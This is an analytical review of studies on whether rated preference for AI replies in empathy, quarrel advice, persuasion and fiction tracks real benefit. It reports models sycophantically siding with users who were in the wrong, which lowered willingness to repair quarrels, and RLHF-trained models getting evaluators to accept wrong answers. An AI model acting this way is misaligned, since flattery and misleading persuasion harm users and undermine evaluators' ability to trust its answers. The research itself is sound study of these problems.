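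Peer supporters don't seem to become more empathetic with experience. Sharma and colleagues estimated that replies on TalkLife averaged only 1.09 out of 6 for empathy on the EPITOME scale, and that supporters expressed 36% less emotional reaction after three years on the platform. A chatbot that reliably acknowledges distress therefore provides something useful that well-meaning people often leave out.

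Marsha Linehan, the psychologist who developed dialectical behavior therapy for people at high risk of suicide, made validation a central part of treatment but also set limits on it. In her account, a therapist validates by communicating that a patient's response makes sense, but should validate only what is valid. A response can be understandable given someone's history and still rest on a mistaken belief or work against the person's goals.

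In Linehan's account, a therapist can validate the nursing student's dread of Sunday dinner without accepting that the family thinks the student is useless. Validation also includes listening closely and accurately reflecting what the patient means. A sincere question can be part of that, so the reply that asks a question isn't necessarily the less validating one by Linehan's definition.

The ten tactics don't capture this distinction. "It makes sense that you're dreading Sunday" and "It makes sense that you never want to see them again" would both count as validation followed by paraphrasing. The high rate of validation in AI replies is therefore weak evidence that models validate too much. Most people who post about their troubles have understandable feelings, so a good supporter might validate something in nearly every reply.

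Gueorguieva and colleagues worry more about the fixed pattern. They argue that a model that responds in much the same way to every situation is partly ignoring the situation, and that context separates helpful empathy from harmful sycophancy. Measures of empathy and sycophancy also overlap. ELEPHANT, one of the sycophancy tests Yang and colleagues used, counts emotional validation toward its score, so a single sentence can make a model look both more empathic and more sycophantic.

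### Cases that would separate the two views

Researchers could test whether raters care about what a reply validates by changing the facts and keeping the reply the same. Suppose a woman writes that her best friend missed her birthday dinner and that she wants to end the friendship. In one version, the friend forgot for the third year in a row, and in the other, the friend was at the hospital with her father. A reply that endorses ending the friendship might be, "You have every right to cut her off." A reply that validates only the feeling might be, "It hurts to sit there waiting for someone who matters to you."

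If raters judge whether validation is warranted, the endorsing reply should score much lower in the hospital version, while the other reply should score well in both versions. If the endorsing reply's score barely falls, raters are rewarding validation regardless of the facts, as the critics suspect.

Couple therapy would test this better than harassment, because validating one partner's account can mean siding against the other, while the target of an insult is entitled to feel hurt. *When ELIZA meets therapists* reports that 830 participants generally rated ChatGPT's replies to couple-therapy vignettes above those of 13 therapists on key principles of therapy. The researchers suggest that the replies' sentiment and use of different parts of speech may explain the difference. The study would have addressed validation more directly if participants had also judged how fair each reply was to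 the absent partner.

To measure how much validation contributes to the models' lead, researchers could remove the validating phrases from AI replies, add similar ones to human replies, and have new raters score both. They could also judge replies that ask questions more fairly by letting the person answer and collecting ratings only after the next reply.

The closest existing evidence comes from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who found that Chatbot Arena voters tended to favor agreement with invalid moral or interpersonal claims, while Community Alignment's annotators did not. Some groups of raters may therefore reward unwarranted validation much more than others do. However, neither group was rating empathy, and agreeing with a claim is different from acknowledging the feeling behind it.

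## Whether the answers people prefer also serve them better

People who ask for advice or comfort usually want more than a pleasant reply, such as to make up with a sister or to feel less anxious. If the replies they prefer also help them most, it matters little in practice whether raters respond to skill or to a pleasing manner. Otherwise, a chatbot can win a blind comparison with a reply that leaves people worse off than the losing reply would have.

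Preference training can help with some requests and do harm with others. The approximation for the gain in raters' approval also works for benefit, if b(y) is how much answer y would help the person who receives it:

$$\text{gain in benefit} \approx \beta \times \text{Cov}(b, r)$$

Suppose b and r both have a standard deviation of 1. They correlate 0.4 on 90% of prompts and −0.3 on the other 10%, which concern quarrels where the user is in the wrong. At β = 0.5, training raises benefit by 0.20 standard deviations on the ordinary prompts and lowers it by 0.15 on the quarrels. The average gain is about 0.17, so users are better off overall even though the advice about quarrels gets worse. Researchers could not detect this from approval scores, so they have to measure outcomes separately for different kinds of request.

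### How often models take the user's side

The strongest evidence that the answers people prefer can diverge from those that serve them better comes from advice about quarrels. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in Science, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models endorse what users have done or plan to do. They used ordinary requests for advice, statements describing harmful actions, and posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. An AI judge labeled the replies to the requests and statements. The endorsement rate is the share of endorsements among replies that clearly endorse or clearly disapprove of the user's action.

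| What users wrote | Endorsement by people | Average endorsement by models |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for advice | 39% | 87% |
| 2,000 posts that Reddit readers judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements describing harmful actions | Not measured | 47% |

Cheng and colleagues write that models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) gives this figure as the average for the first two sets. The 49% must be in percentage points. On the requests for advice, the models' rate was more than double people's, a difference of 48 points. On the Reddit posts, people's rate was zero, so a percentage increase would be meaningless. That rate was zero because the researchers chose only posts that readers had judged against the writer.

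The endorsement rate leaves out most replies, since most took no clear side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the paper gives the counts for the requests for advice. People endorsed the user in 12% of all their replies and disapproved in 19%. The models endorsed the user in about 25% of theirs on average and disapproved in about 3%, making them about twice as likely as people to endorse and about a sixth as likely to disapprove.

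The models' endorsements could be hard to recognize. One user asked whether they were wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. A model replied that this was unconventional but seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

### What endorsement does to people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to see how such replies affect people.

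In the first, 804 participants imagined being the writer of one of four Reddit posts. Readers had judged the writers to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with them. One writer had announced his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Each participant read a reply that either took the writer's side or said the writer was in the wrong. The researchers also made some replies warm and human-like and others neutral and machine-like. Participants then wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel and answered questions about the situation and the reply.

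The second experiment used the neutral replies, all written by an AI, with 801 new participants. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had.

In the third, 800 participants recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot was GPT-4o, instructed to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified.

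The table shows how much a sycophantic reply changed ratings on seven-point scales, compared with a disapproving one. Willingness to repair combines apologizing, doing something to make things better, and changing one's own behavior.

| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, varying the style | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, varying the stated source | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
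| Own quarrel, live chat | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. They also trusted the source more and were more willing to return to it with similar questions. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received a disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a sycophantic one.

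A neutral tone did not change participants' belief that they were right or their willingness to repair the quarrel, so making a chatbot sound less friendly would not prevent this effect. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but the stated source did not change how much the reply influenced these judgments.

The live chat also nearly separates sympathy from endorsement, because the instructions told both versions of the chatbot to be polite and empathic and to acknowledge the user's feelings. The versions differed in whether they sided with the user about what the user had done, and participants preferred the one that did. This suggests that people won't rate a kind but candid reply as highly as an endorsing one. However, the candid version had to maintain that the user was in the wrong whatever the facts were, so a chatbot that criticized users only when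 the facts warranted it might have earned better ratings.

None of the experiments included a neutral reply, so they can't show how much of the difference came from endorsement making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues explain that they left one out because replies meant to be neutral often came across as implicit approval.

For the live chat, the researchers deliberately chose kinds of quarrel in which either side might have a good case. Nobody established that the participants owed anyone an apology, and some may have been better off not offering one. The imagined quarrels are stronger evidence of harm, because Reddit readers had judged the original poster to be in the wrong. All three experiments measured intentions right after the reply, so they don't show how many real quarrels went unresolved.

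The other person in the quarrel took no part in the ratings. In the live chats, the sycophantic chatbot mentioned that person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its messages, far less often than the disapproving one did. Participants may not have noticed the omission. Stanford University's article reports that participants called both chatbots objective at the same rate, and concludes that users could not tell when an AI was being overly agreeable. The preprint's evidence for this is weak, because only 7% of one group and 8% of the other mentioned objectivity when describing the conversation in their own words.

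A reply in Science, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, calls sycophancy a predictable by-product of training on user preferences. Cheng and colleagues' experiments can't confirm that, because the experiments used instructions to produce sycophancy. Yang and colleagues' comparison of training stages suggests that supervised fine-tuning was the larger source of sycophancy, at least in three small open models.

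### Enjoying a conversation and thinking harder

Hall and Hart (2026) tested a milder kind of disagreement in a study in *Computers in Human Behavior*. Lee (2026) describes the experiment in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees with them"). Each of 438 participants picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, one challenged it, and the third was a popular chatbot with its default behavior.

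People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed talking to it more and were more willing to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth. The default chatbot's results were similar to the validating one's for liking, enjoyment and depth of thought.

Longer messages can be a sign of harder thinking, but people also write more when they have to defend themselves. As Lee points out, Hall and Hart didn't test whether anyone made a better decision. The experiment also covered only one conversation about one kind of problem, and a challenging chatbot might gain or lose appeal over months of use.

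The result for the default chatbot agrees with a check in Cheng and colleagues' preprint. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the conversations from the live chat, without the special instructions, and both models endorsed users at rates close to the sycophantic chatbot's. But the news site PsyPost describes an experiment in which an empathetic chatbot gave people a greater sense of belonging than a factual one, and the default chatbot resembled the factual one. Default models may be quick to take a user's side without being especially good at making the user feel connected.

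### Approval and correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested models on question answering and programming, where researchers can check each answer. After RLHF with an imperfect reward, the models were no more accurate, but human evaluators accepted more of their wrong answers.

The researchers also tried rewarding a model only for being right, which meant giving a correct answer in the question task and writing a program that passed every test in programming. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. The training did nothing to improve the model's explanations in the question task, and evaluators often found them unconvincing and said they were unsure of the answer.

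Approval and correctness can therefore each rise without the other. The models date from 2024, and developers now often check this kind of work automatically. The result still matters for empathy and advice, where no such check exists and a persuasive wrong answer is harder to catch. It also gives some support to ratings. The evaluators' low approval partly reflected a real fault, because a correct answer with a poor explanation is of limited use to someone who can't tell that it is correct.

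### Symptoms and loneliness

Other studies measure how people are doing after weeks of using a chatbot. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial of Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built for mental health treatment. According to C4TBH's research summary, *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, they recruited 210 adults with major depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and assigned each person either to use Therabot or to join a waitlist.

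Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that symptoms of all three conditions improved more in the Therabot group. Participants also said they could trust and communicate with Therabot to a degree comparable to working with a mental health professional, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

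A waitlist is a weak comparison because the people on it know they are getting no treatment from the study. Regular attention and the expectation of improvement could account for part of the Therabot group's progress. The trial shows that Therabot was better than waiting, but no group saw a therapist, so participants' comparison of Therabot with a professional was only their impression.

Training for approval may also have contributed little to the benefit. According to *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, National Elf Service's appraisal of the trial, Heinz and colleagues suggest that Therabot helped partly because it was grounded in established psychotherapies and people could use it at any hour. They contrast it with companion chatbots, which can be very engaging but which nobody has trained or evaluated for treating clinical symptoms. A chatbot can thus be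 both well liked and helpful, particularly when its developers aim directly to help users.

A study of loneliness did compare a chatbot with a person. For two weeks, 296 first-semester university students either exchanged daily messages with a chatbot called Sam, exchanged them with a randomly chosen first-year student, or wrote a short journal entry. The researchers designed Sam to give consistent support based on research about relationships. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness than talking to an AI chatbot* that texting with the other student reduced loneliness, while talking to Sam didn't.

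The students who did better than the chatbot Sam had no special training in empathy, unlike the crisis volunteers and professionals whom chatbots have beaten on ratings. The students' messages may have been no better written than Sam's. But another first-year student can meet for lunch and may be lonely too, an advantage a chatbot lacks however well it writes. Ratings of single messages therefore leave out much of what matters for relieving loneliness.

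How people feel during or right after a conversation depends more on the partner's manner. In *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?* (Folk, Yu and Dunn), 801 participants shared good news with a supportive or a less supportive partner, which they believed was either a person or a chatbot. Their feelings afterward depended on how supportive the partner was, not on whether they thought it was human. Beliefs about the partner mattered more for closeness. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Heinrichs and Schiller, 2026) found that the AI's advantage appeared only when it was labeled as human. Immediate feelings can therefore favor a chatbot, but the loneliness study suggests they are a poor guide to how people feel two weeks later.

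### Donations to charity

The most impressive result for models on a measure other than ratings comes from fundraising. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, so low effort probably doesn't explain their results. Participants exchanged messages with the AI or a canvasser for about ten minutes, without being told which it was, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

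People who talked to an experienced, well-paid canvasser gave about 7 pence more on average than people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Those who talked to Claude gave about 21 pence more than the neutral group, over three times the canvassers' effect. Participants also found Claude more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. Claude's advantage appeared in donations as well as ratings, so it isn't just a quirk of rating scales.

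The same team's experiments on political opinions suggest that the models' advantage comes from writing more and replying faster. The models averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while elite debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models' lead over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points on a 100-point scale to zero. Participants' ratings of the models' arguments fell by about 12 points, and their ratings of how well the models understood them fell by about 7.

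Much of the advantage here evidently came from length, but length changed opinions as well as ratings. The longer text contained about three times as many factual claims, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't repeat this test with donations. They also didn't compare models from different stages of training, so their results don't show whether preference training made the models persuasive.

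Persuasion can benefit someone other than the person persuaded. The donation clearly helped Save the Children, but the participants had less money afterward, and the study doesn't show whether they were glad to have given it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, sycophantic chatbots persuaded people that they had no need to apologize. A reply can be persuasive even when what it argues for is neither true nor in the reader's interest, and such a reply doesn't serve the reader.

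Participants could hardly judge the truth of what they heard. When a larger share of a persuader's claims were inaccurate, people were barely more likely to think their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people's feeling that they had learned a lot. This also weakens one of Hall and Hart's findings, because their participants may have felt they learned more from the challenging chatbot without actually learning more.

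The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave the participants another £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on the amount participants donated. Among the people who answered again about their political opinions, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable.

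### Which outcomes follow approval

| Outcome | Relation to approval | Comparison with a human helper |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings right after sharing good news | Better with a supportive partner | Only in what participants believed about the partner |
| Donation after one conversation | Both favored the AI | Yes, professional canvassers |
| Symptoms of mental illness | Both good for a purpose-built chatbot | No, a waitlist |
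| Loneliness after two weeks | A supportive chatbot brought no relief | Yes, a random fellow student |
| Length and depth of a person's own reflection | Greater with the less popular chatbot | No |
| Willingness to repair a quarrel | Lower after the better-rated replies | No |
| Correctness of an answer | Each can rise without the other | No |

Approval is most informative about effects that people can feel during the conversation or act on immediately, and least informative when the benefit depends on a fact they can't check or on someone outside the conversation, such as the other person in a quarrel. Empathy studies often use messages from people in distress, many of whom mainly want to feel better. For them, the preferred reply may well be the more helpful one. The risk that it is less helpful is greater when they also ask for a verdict, as the man who read his girlfriend's messages did.

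Few of these studies compare AI with a human helper. Cheng and colleagues compared how often models and people endorsed users, but all the replies in their experiments came from an AI. The experiments show that endorsing replies did worse than disapproving ones. Because friends also take sides, this doesn't show whether an ordinary chatbot's advice leaves people worse off than a friend's. To test this directly, researchers could give people with a real quarrel advice from either a chatbot or a counselor, collect their ratings that day, and ask both parties a month later how they are getting along.

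## Stories and essays judged by ordinary readers and by professional writers

Researchers can't easily check whether a story did its readers any good, but they can compare the judgments of different kinds of readers. If models win because training has fitted them to the tastes of typical annotators, their advantage should shrink or reverse among judges with other standards, and change when a developer trains a model toward something else. If skill in writing consists of pleasing readers, the advantage should hold across many kinds of readers, though defenders of this view who follow Hume would give practiced judges more weight.

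### Imitating fifty authors

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested both parts of the prediction. They recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs in creative writing. The writers and three AI models produced passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Annie Ernaux. The instructions contained 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style, and a detailed account of what the new passage should contain. The writers earned $75 per passage and had no time limit, so haste probably doesn't explain their results.

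GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers. The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one, and trained the copy to write the passage from its description. This training was SFT on published books and used no preference data.

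The MFA writers and 516 college graduates recruited online then compared AI passages with human ones without knowing the source. The MFA writers never judged their own work. In separate tasks, readers chose the better-written passage or the one closer to the author's style. The two groups made a total of 10,920 judgments.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report their results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread here. Each ratio is the odds that readers choose the AI passage divided by the odds that they choose the human one. Because readers must choose one of the two, the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. A win rate of 58% means odds of about 1.4 to 1, but an odds ratio of about 1.9. The table gives the odds ratios with the AI's win rates in brackets. The researchers reported the win rates for the fine-tuned models, and the others are calculated from the odds ratios in the same way.

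| Readers and question | Prompted models | GPT-4o fine-tuned on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| MFA writers, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| MFA writers, style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| College graduates, quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| College graduates, style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |

The prompted models lost badly among the MFA writers but won modestly on quality among the college graduates, as the critics would predict. The graduates hardly agreed with one another, though, so the 57% is an average of very mixed tastes. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.08 for the quality of the prompted passages, compared with 0.41 for the MFA writers.

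### What training on books changed

After the models were fine-tuned, the MFA writers preferred the AI's passages on both questions. This suggests that they had disapproved of the prompted models' passages because of the default style, and not because the models were unable to write prose that experts like. The passages were short and the researchers supplied their content, so the evidence doesn't show that a model can invent a good plot or sustain a novel.

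Fine-tuning might have taught GPT-4o new skills as well as changing its style. If it learned more from every additional book, models trained on authors with more published work should have improved more. Chakrabarty and colleagues found no such relationship, although even the smallest collections may have been enough. The style comparison was also uneven, because the writers saw 20 excerpts while the fine-tuned models learned from complete works. That advantage matters less for quality, where the AI's lead among MFA writers was much smaller.

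The two columns of the table are not perfectly comparable because the fine-tuned results cover fewer authors and only one of the three models. When the researchers combined both groups of readers, fine-tuning raised the AI's win rate on quality for 24 of the 30 authors, with a median gain of 13 percentage points.

Critics can point to the reversal to show that expert approval depended on what the developer had trained the model to produce, so the wins among ordinary readers didn't establish a general skill at writing. Defenders can reply that the model already had most of the ability and that a round of training, at a median cost of $81 per author, brought it out.

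It is harder for critics to explain why the college graduates' preference for the AI on quality rose from 57% to 70% after the researchers trained the model away from its usual style. If they had liked the AI's passages mainly for that style, their approval should have fallen. They apparently liked prose modeled on prize-winning authors even more. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models favor jargon and vagueness more than people do, and the chatbots' literary style may likewise be more pronounced than ordinary readers like.

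The experiment can't show whether preference training created the default style, because it didn't include base or SFT versions of the prompted models.

### What reward models learn about writing

Another way to examine the cause is to compare reward models' scores with experts' judgments. Preference training maximizes these scores, so if it pushes prose away from what experts like, the two should differ.

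Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, built a test called WritingPreferenceBench from 1,800 pairs of AI-written texts. The texts are in English and Chinese, and their genres range from poetry to advertising copy. The researchers removed texts with serious errors and pairs with large differences in length, and trained annotators scored the remaining texts for creative quality. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better and the scores differed by at least one point on a four-point scale.

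Four reward models of the usual kind, which turn a text directly into a score, picked the better text 52.7% of the time on average. Ying and colleagues describe this as a drop of 42 points from the 95% that reward models achieve on RewardBench. RewardBench is a different test, with tasks about safety, facts and following instructions, so the drop doesn't measure how removing errors and length differences from the same pairs would affect accuracy.

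One of the four reward models was built for mathematics, and its English scores are identical to another model's in seven of the eight genres, which suggests a copying error. Leaving out the mathematics model and the other model's English scores raises the average to about 55%. The preferred and rejected texts are also only loosely matched for length, since the lengths of the preferred English texts vary three times as much as those of the rejected ones.

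Reward models that wrote out their reasoning before choosing did better, with three such models averaging about 65% across both languages. The 81.8% that Ying and colleagues emphasize is the best score among the three on English texts. Ordinary reward models did poorly enough to suggest that optimizing against them would do little for creative quality and would strengthen whatever else they reward.

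Reward models can learn popular taste in fiction if their training data are about fiction. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to prompts. The story with more upvotes counted as the winner, but only if it was posted later, so that it hadn't had more time to collect votes. They also balanced the pairs so that longer stories did not win more often.

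The best of these models matched Reddit's votes on 78% of a separate test set, compared with 73% for the best general chatbot used as a judge. Fein and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and asked crowdworkers to compare the stories that a reward model ranked highest and lowest. The crowdworkers chose the top-ranked story 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked one 41% of the time. This gap is small for the best and worst of 64 stories by the model's ranking, so what the model learned from human fiction carried over only partly to AI fiction.

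Upvotes are also an imperfect measure of literary quality. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that people vote partly for social reasons and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and educated. The researchers read 50 of the pairs and found that the winners often had a surprising twist or a good joke.

Professional writers' edits provide a different standard. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used a collection of AI-written paragraphs that professionals had edited, with scores for each paragraph before and after. They trained a reward model to recognize the edited version and predict the scores, then tested it on five sets of comparisons. The table shows how often it and two general-purpose models agreed with the human verdicts:

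| Texts compared | Whose verdict | Model trained on edits | General reward model (Skywork) | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI texts and human texts | Experts | 99.8% | 90.3% | 7.5% |
| Longer stories by AI and people | Experts | 80.6% | 68.1% | 56.2% |
| AI drafts and edited versions | Experts | 72.6% | 54.2% | 37.8% |
| Acclaimed authors and MFA students imitating them | Experts | 67.3% | 34.0% | 47.7% |
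| Chatbot answers on Chatbot Arena | Website visitors | 51.0% | 55.8% | 55.4% |

The model trained on professionals' edits did no better than chance at predicting Arena votes. This suggests that professionals and Arena voters value different things, but none of the models tested reached 60% accuracy on these votes, so much of the failure may be due to noise. The general reward model disagreed with the experts about two thirds of the time when both texts were by people. GPT-4o disagreed with them even more often when one text was by an AI. Developers have used GPT-4o to label preference data, so AI feedback could move a model further from expert taste than human feedback would.

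Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu also tested whether a developer could optimize writing for professional taste. They had models draft fiction, nonfiction and marketing copy, produced 20 edited versions of each draft, and used the reward model to select the best. Nine professional writers then ranked the original draft, a random edit and the selected edit. The selected edits had the best average rank, 1.58, compared with 2.09 for random edits and 2.26 for the drafts. The writers agreed with the reward model's preferences 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when its scores differed by more than a point. Developers can therefore optimize for professional approval too, and a win achieved this way would raise the same questions as a win among ordinary readers.

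### Recognizable habits of AI prose

Writers who use AI complain of clichés, repetition, missing subtext, and predictable endings that state a moral, according to *Fabula* (2026), a paper about a storytelling tool developed with writers. It adds that newer models seem to be improving. Other habits are noticeable only when many texts are compared. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) reviews a comparison of 5,760 poems by GPT models with 3,874 by people, in which the models favored rhyme, four-line stanzas, and the word "we". It also describes a study in which AI stories repeated plot elements from one attempt to the next, while people rarely came up with the same plot.

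A reader who compares one AI story with one human story can't notice this sort of repetition. The annotators who supply training data usually can't either, since they also compare individual answers. Preference training therefore does little to discourage a device that works once but becomes tiresome by the twentieth use.

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, studied one such device, antithesis, in which a writer makes a claim by rejecting an alternative. They compared papers on language technology from 2019 and 2026. The phrase "rather than" rose from 0.13 to 0.99 uses per thousand words. "X, not Y" also became much more common, but "not X but Y" increased only modestly. In papers that GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol wrote from real titles and abstracts, "rather than" was even more common.

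Two of the researchers judged a sample of these uses without knowing where each came from. One found 11.5% of the 2026 uses annoying and the other 8.3%, and they rarely objected to the same ones. But a 2026 paper contains eight uses on average, so the researchers estimate that about half of the papers include at least one use that would annoy each of them.

People who rate individual answers seem to like the phrase "rather than". In two sets of human preference data, answers containing it had 1.37 and 1.24 times the odds of winning, after adjusting for length. In an otherwise even contest, that would mean win rates of about 58% and 55%. These are correlations, and those answers may have had other merits. Four open reward models also scored sentences higher with a "rather than" clause than without it. Most of the gain came from the added length, but some remained in comparison with a clause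 of the same length without a contrast.

Evidence from training stages suggests otherwise. Zamaraeva and colleagues had three versions of the open model Tülu 3 write papers, and "rather than" was no more common after preference training than after SFT. They suspect that commercial developers' preference data or training objectives made the phrase common in newer models, but outsiders can't examine these. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern for sycophancy, which preferences favored but preference training increased little in small open models.

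### Models from 2026

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon tested models from 2024, and nobody appears to have published a comparable test of leading 2026 models with expert judges. The closest evidence is a New York Times quiz from March 2026, which Chakrabarty and colleagues cite. More than 86,000 ordinary readers compared passages by AI and human writers, and 54% preferred the AI's. These readers chose to take a quiz about AI, but the result is close to the 57% of college graduates who preferred the older models' writing.

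Newer models still have recognizable styles. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each identified the company behind 98% of the stories, news articles and opinion pieces generated by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A reader might not notice or dislike the features that let another model identify a text's origin.

### Whether experts are a neutral standard

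Defenders can object that professional writers are biased too. They follow literary fashions, compete with AI for work, and may mark down any text they suspect a machine wrote. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, the MFA writers who judged the passages had also written the human ones, so they may have favored writing habits they shared.

Some of the results fit this objection. The MFA writers were less likely to choose passages that the detection software Pangram rated as more likely to be AI-written. When judging style, their odds of choosing a passage were 6.3 times lower at the top of Pangram's scale than at the bottom. The college graduates showed no such aversion. Cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the effect among MFA writers, and three measured features of style together accounted for about a quarter. The rest could reflect suspicion, or flaws that the researchers didn't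 measure.

The fine-tuned passages show that the MFA writers didn't object to AI prose they couldn't recognize. Pangram flagged 3% of these passages, compared with 97% of the prompted ones. But fine-tuning changed the prose as well as removing the signs that AI wrote it, so the reversal doesn't show whether the experts had objected to the prose itself or to those signs.

Readers can also suspect the wrong text. Two readers in Zamaraeva and colleagues' study were more likely to attribute a passage to AI if it contained antithesis, yet they couldn't reliably tell GPT-written papers from papers published in 2019. Such suspicions now affect literary prizes. The writer who went on to win the Commonwealth Short Story Prize faced accusations of AI use in May 2026.

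Experts can also dislike a familiar device for reasons other than prejudice, however. An editor who has read the same closing moral in a hundred submissions may object to it because it is common, which a first-time reader wouldn't know. Researchers could distinguish this objection from prejudice by giving experts human-written passages with the same clichés and varying whether the label names a person or an AI. If the experts disliked the passages equally under both labels, their objection would be to the prose.

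Experts' choices can also conflict with their own beliefs about good writing. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, interviewed expert writers after what appears to be the same experiment, but with a smaller group of ordinary readers. Learning that they had preferred AI passages in blind comparisons shook the writers' confidence in their taste and led some to question what good writing is. They probably would not have defended the prose they chose if they had known its source.
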